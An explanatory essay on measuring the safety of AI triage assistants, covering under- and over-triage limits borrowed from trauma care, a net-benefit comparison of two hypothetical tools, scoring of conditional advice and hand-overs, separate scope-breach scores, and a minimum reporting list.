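Patwardhan and colleagues found no authoritative limit on triage errors for adults who seek advice remotely, so they based their 5% limit for urgent under-triage partly on trauma care, where ambulance crews decide which injured patients to take to a specialist trauma centre. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the American targets as at most 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage. Under-triage is the share of seriously injured patients whom crews take to other hospitals, and over-triage is the share of patients with minor or moderate injuries whom they take to a trauma centre.

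Trauma systems often miss these targets. A review cited by Newgard and colleagues found under-triage of 14% to 34% and over-triage of 12% to 31%. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that no trauma team met 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients (24.0%) when they reached hospital in 2023. Norway defines under-triage by whether a trauma team receives the patient, while the American definition depends on which hospital the crew chooses.

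The limits also vary. The Dutch maximum for under-triage is 10%, according to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, which also reports no universal agreement on over-triage. *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* gives the American ceiling for over-triage as 50% rather than 35%. The July 2025 revision of the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires trauma centres to review their over- and under-triage rates, but that requirement sets no numerical limit. The College released a new edition in October 2026 that takes effect in October 2027.

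There are good reasons not to apply these trauma limits directly to people at home. They may be too loose for what is at stake and too strict for what a text conversation can achieve. An under-triaged trauma patient is already with an ambulance crew and will still reach a hospital, but if an assistant under-triages Ruth on a Sunday evening, she may see nobody, which argues for a stricter limit. Over-triage after an accident usually changes which hospital a patient goes to, whereas over-escalation at home creates a visit that would not otherwise have happened. A text assistant also can't examine the patient or measure blood pressure, as an ambulance crew can.

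Even an under-triage rate from a trauma study may not be comparable with the 5% target. *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center* found under-triage in nearly one in four children but warns against that comparison, because it included only children who eventually reached the centre. A health service would have the same problem if it calculated its assistant's miss rate only from patients who later reached its own clinicians.

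### Two tools and 10,000 contacts

Suppose a health service expects 10,000 contacts, of which 200 are emergencies, and has to choose between two tools.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
| Specificity | 70% | 90% |
| Emergencies found | 190 | 170 |
| Emergencies missed | 10 | 30 |
| Needless escalations | 2,940 | 980 |
| Accuracy | 70.5% | 89.9% |

Tool B is much more accurate than tool A, but telling everyone to stay at home would be even more accurate, at 98%. Tool A just meets both American trauma targets, with 5% under-triage and 30% over-triage. Tool B fails the under-triage target because it misses 15% of emergencies.

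Tool A's over-triage would look much worse, at 94%, if the service divided needless escalations by all escalations instead of by everyone without an emergency. Tool B's would be 85%. Some trauma studies calculate over-triage this way. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* reports over-triage of 97.3% for criteria based on how the injury happened, which flagged 333 patients, nine of them severely injured. Comparing that figure with a 35% target based on the other denominator would be meaningless.

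Compared with tool B, tool A finds 20 more emergencies and causes 1,960 more needless escalations, or 98 for each additional emergency. Tool A is therefore the better choice if missing an emergency is more than 98 times as bad as escalating someone needlessly, which can't be determined statistically.

*Net benefit* makes this judgement explicit. It subtracts needless escalations from the emergencies found, after scaling them by how much they matter:

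net benefit = *TP* / *N* − (*FP* / *N*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

*TP* is the number of emergencies the tool escalated, *FP* the number of needless escalations and *N* the number of contacts. The threshold *p* is the probability of an emergency above which escalating is worthwhile, as calculated earlier for a nurse. If a missed emergency is 49 times as bad as a needless escalation, *p* is 2% and *p* / (1 − *p*) is 1/49.

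With that ratio, net benefit is 0.0190 − 0.2940/49 = 0.0130 for tool A and 0.0170 − 0.0980/49 = 0.0150 for tool B, so tool B is better. Its net benefit equals that of a tool that found 150 emergencies in 10,000 contacts with no needless escalations. The equivalent figure for tool A is 130 emergencies.

The result can change with the ratio of harms and the share of contacts that are emergencies. The table shows the same calculation for a service where 10% of contacts are emergencies, perhaps because most of its patients have heart disease. All figures are per 10,000 contacts.

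| Harm of a missed emergency, relative to a needless escalation | Tool A, 2% emergencies | Tool B, 2% emergencies | Tool A, 10% emergencies | Tool B, 10% emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | −104 | 72 | 680 | 760 |
| 49 times | 130 | 150 | 895 | 832 |
| 98 times | 160 | 160 | 922 | 841 |
| 250 times | 178 | 166 | 939 | 846 |

If one missed emergency counts as much as 49 needless escalations, tool B is better when 2% of contacts are emergencies, but tool A is better when 10% are. For each additional emergency it finds, tool A makes 98 more needless escalations than tool B at 2%, but only 18 more at 10%. The two tools are equally good at about 3.9%. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as the percentage of emergencies changes, which is doubtful, since patients with known heart disease may describe their symptoms differently.

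A negative net benefit means that the service would do better to escalate nobody. The service should also compare each tool with escalating everybody. When 2% of contacts are emergencies, tool B is the best of the four options for ratios between about 6 and 98, and tool A is best between 98 and 686. Above 686, sending everyone to emergency care is better than using either tool, so a service should not choose an enormous ratio just to appear cautious.

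Net benefit also treats every needless escalation as equally harmful, although each does more harm when a department is full. With 1,000 contacts a day, tool A would send the department about 294 people who did not need to come, compared with 98 for tool B. On a busy evening, those patients could delay treatment for someone with a heart attack. A service should therefore publish the expected number of escalations per day next to the net benefit, and ask clinicians and patients which ratios of harm they find reasonable.

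### What a conversation adds to the measurement

These calculations assume that each contact produces one clear decision. A conversation may produce several, and the assistant may withdraw good advice when the patient objects. Evaluators should therefore base the main score on the last advice the patient received. They should separately count conversations with earlier unsafe advice, since the patient may have acted on it.

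The evaluator should also measure the delay between the patient first reporting a red flag and the assistant giving the right advice, in minutes as well as replies. Telling Ruth to call an ambulance in the second reply is much better than telling her 20 minutes later. As with time to breach, leaving out conversations where the advice never came would make the average delay look too short.

An assistant can under-escalate because it misjudged a symptom or because it never asked about it. To separate these causes, each test case should include red flags that the patient reveals only when asked. If Ruth's pain spreads to her jaw and the assistant doesn't ask about it, the developer needs to fix the assistant's questioning. If she reports it and the assistant still recommends waiting until Monday, the triage rule or the model's judgement is at fault.

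*Conditional advice* is harder to score. In the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 34 of 48 free-text answers to the emergency cases made escalation depend on information the model had not been given. They call for tests in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask questions and then revise its advice. The evaluator can then score the part of the advice that applies to the patient. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth to call an ambulance if the tightness comes on at rest, and otherwise to see a doctor on Monday. Her tightness comes on only when she climbs stairs, so the evaluator should score the advice as telling her to see a doctor on Monday. If a patient can't tell whether the condition is met, the advice should count as incomplete unless it also covers that situation.

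Hand-overs need their own category. In the Danish study, physicians could rate a nurse's decision to redirect a call as the best decision if they would expect a nurse to do so. Evaluators should likewise give an assistant credit for handing over a doubtful case. But if every hand-over counted as correct, an assistant could get a perfect score by handing over every patient, so evaluators should also publish the share of needless hand-overs.

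A hand-over can also fail after the assistant has made the right decision. Suppose tool A recognises 190 of 200 emergencies, 95% of its hand-overs reach a clinician in time, and 90% of those patients follow the clinician's advice. Only about 162 of the 200 get the care they need, so the whole service has a sensitivity of 81%, compared with 95% for the tool alone. Improving the hand-over might save more people than improving the model.

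Testers can easily check whether patients understood the advice, but this is often overlooked. They can ask patients to explain in their own words where they will go and by when, then contact them a day or two later to ask what they did. Sexton and colleagues note that there is little research on how patients experience and follow advice about when to seek further help. Kopka and Feufel treat tests on written cases as a first stage, followed by a study of the decisions people make with the tool and then clinical trials with real patients. That order is sensible because a tool that fails on clear written cases shouldn't reach patients, and passing them is weak evidence that anyone will go to hospital when they should.

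### Why scope breaches need a separate score

Escalation errors and scope breaches should be scored separately, because a combined safety score can hide missed emergencies. Suppose an evaluator tests two assistants in 100 conversations, ten of them emergencies. The first assistant never says anything out of scope, but it also never escalates anyone, so it misses all ten emergencies. The second escalates every emergency but sometimes names a disease.

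| | Quiet assistant | Talkative assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations without a scope breach | 100 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Correct escalation decisions | 90 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Average of the two scores | 95% | 91.5% |
| Emergencies missed | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The quiet assistant gets the best combined score even though it misses every emergency. Changing the weights might reverse the order, but good behaviour in harmless conversations could still make up for failing to escalate in dangerous ones. Each kind of failure should have its own limit, and an assistant should have to stay within all of them.

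The evaluator should also count conversations that contain both failures, because a falsely reassuring diagnosis may be why a patient doesn't seek help.

### A minimum reporting list

The sample size a test needs depends mainly on the number of emergencies. Kopka and Feufel recommend a power analysis, with at least 45 written cases as a practical minimum. An influential 2015 study used 45, of which 15 were emergencies. If a tool recognised all 15, its true miss rate could still be as high as 18%. By the same rule as for scope breaches, a service would need 59 emergencies without a miss to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. At one emergency in 50 contacts, finding 59 would take about 2,950 ordinary contacts, so most tests will have to include extra emergencies and adjust the results to the expected share. Verily's test had a much larger sample, but under their assumptions its planners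 still expected only a 71% chance of meeting all three limits.

Kopka and Feufel also suggest dropping cases on which the better tools do no better than the weaker ones. This helps rank tools, but a safety test should keep any such case that physicians consider a realistic emergency, because nearly every tool may be missing it.

Subgroup results can reveal failures that don't show up in an average. In randomly selected Danish calls, Graversen and colleagues found no link between under-triage and the time of day. Among callers aged 30 or over with abdominal pain, though, clinically relevant under-triage was 13.2% at night and 6.4% at other times. In Norway, 38 of the 254 under-triaged trauma patients died, and 37 of those 38 had been injured in low-energy falls. Small subgroups can't provide much reassurance, however, because an assistant that misses none of 20 emergencies among older patients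 could still have a true miss rate of about 14% for them.

Language models can also give different answers to the same case, a problem that Kopka and Feufel leave to future research. When results differ between the people who enter the cases, they recommend taking the most common result. Doing the same for repeated runs of a model would be dangerous. If an assistant correctly sends a patient to hospital in eight runs out of ten, the case would be scored as correct, even though two in ten such patients would be told to wait. More runs give a better estimate for that case, but they don't make up for having too few different cases.

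A report on a restricted assistant should include at least the following:

- the exact version of the assistant, including its model, instructions and safeguards, and who paid for the test
- the source of the cases, and the share of emergencies in the test and in the intended service
- the reference standard, who applied it, what they could see, how often they disagreed and how they settled ties
- the number of emergencies as well as the total number of cases, with confidence intervals and any limits set in advance
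- the full table of needed and assigned levels, with the denominator for every error rate
- net benefit for several ratios of harm at the expected share of emergencies, and the number of needless escalations per day
- the delay before emergency advice, missed red-flag questions, the scoring rule for conditional advice, and hand-overs that failed or went unread
- the number of patients who left early, and what the others understood and did
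- scope breaches per conversation, and the number of conversations with both a breach and under-escalation
- results by age, sex, language, main symptom and time of day, with the number of emergencies in each group
- the number of runs per case, how often all runs agreed, and the least urgent advice given for each emergency
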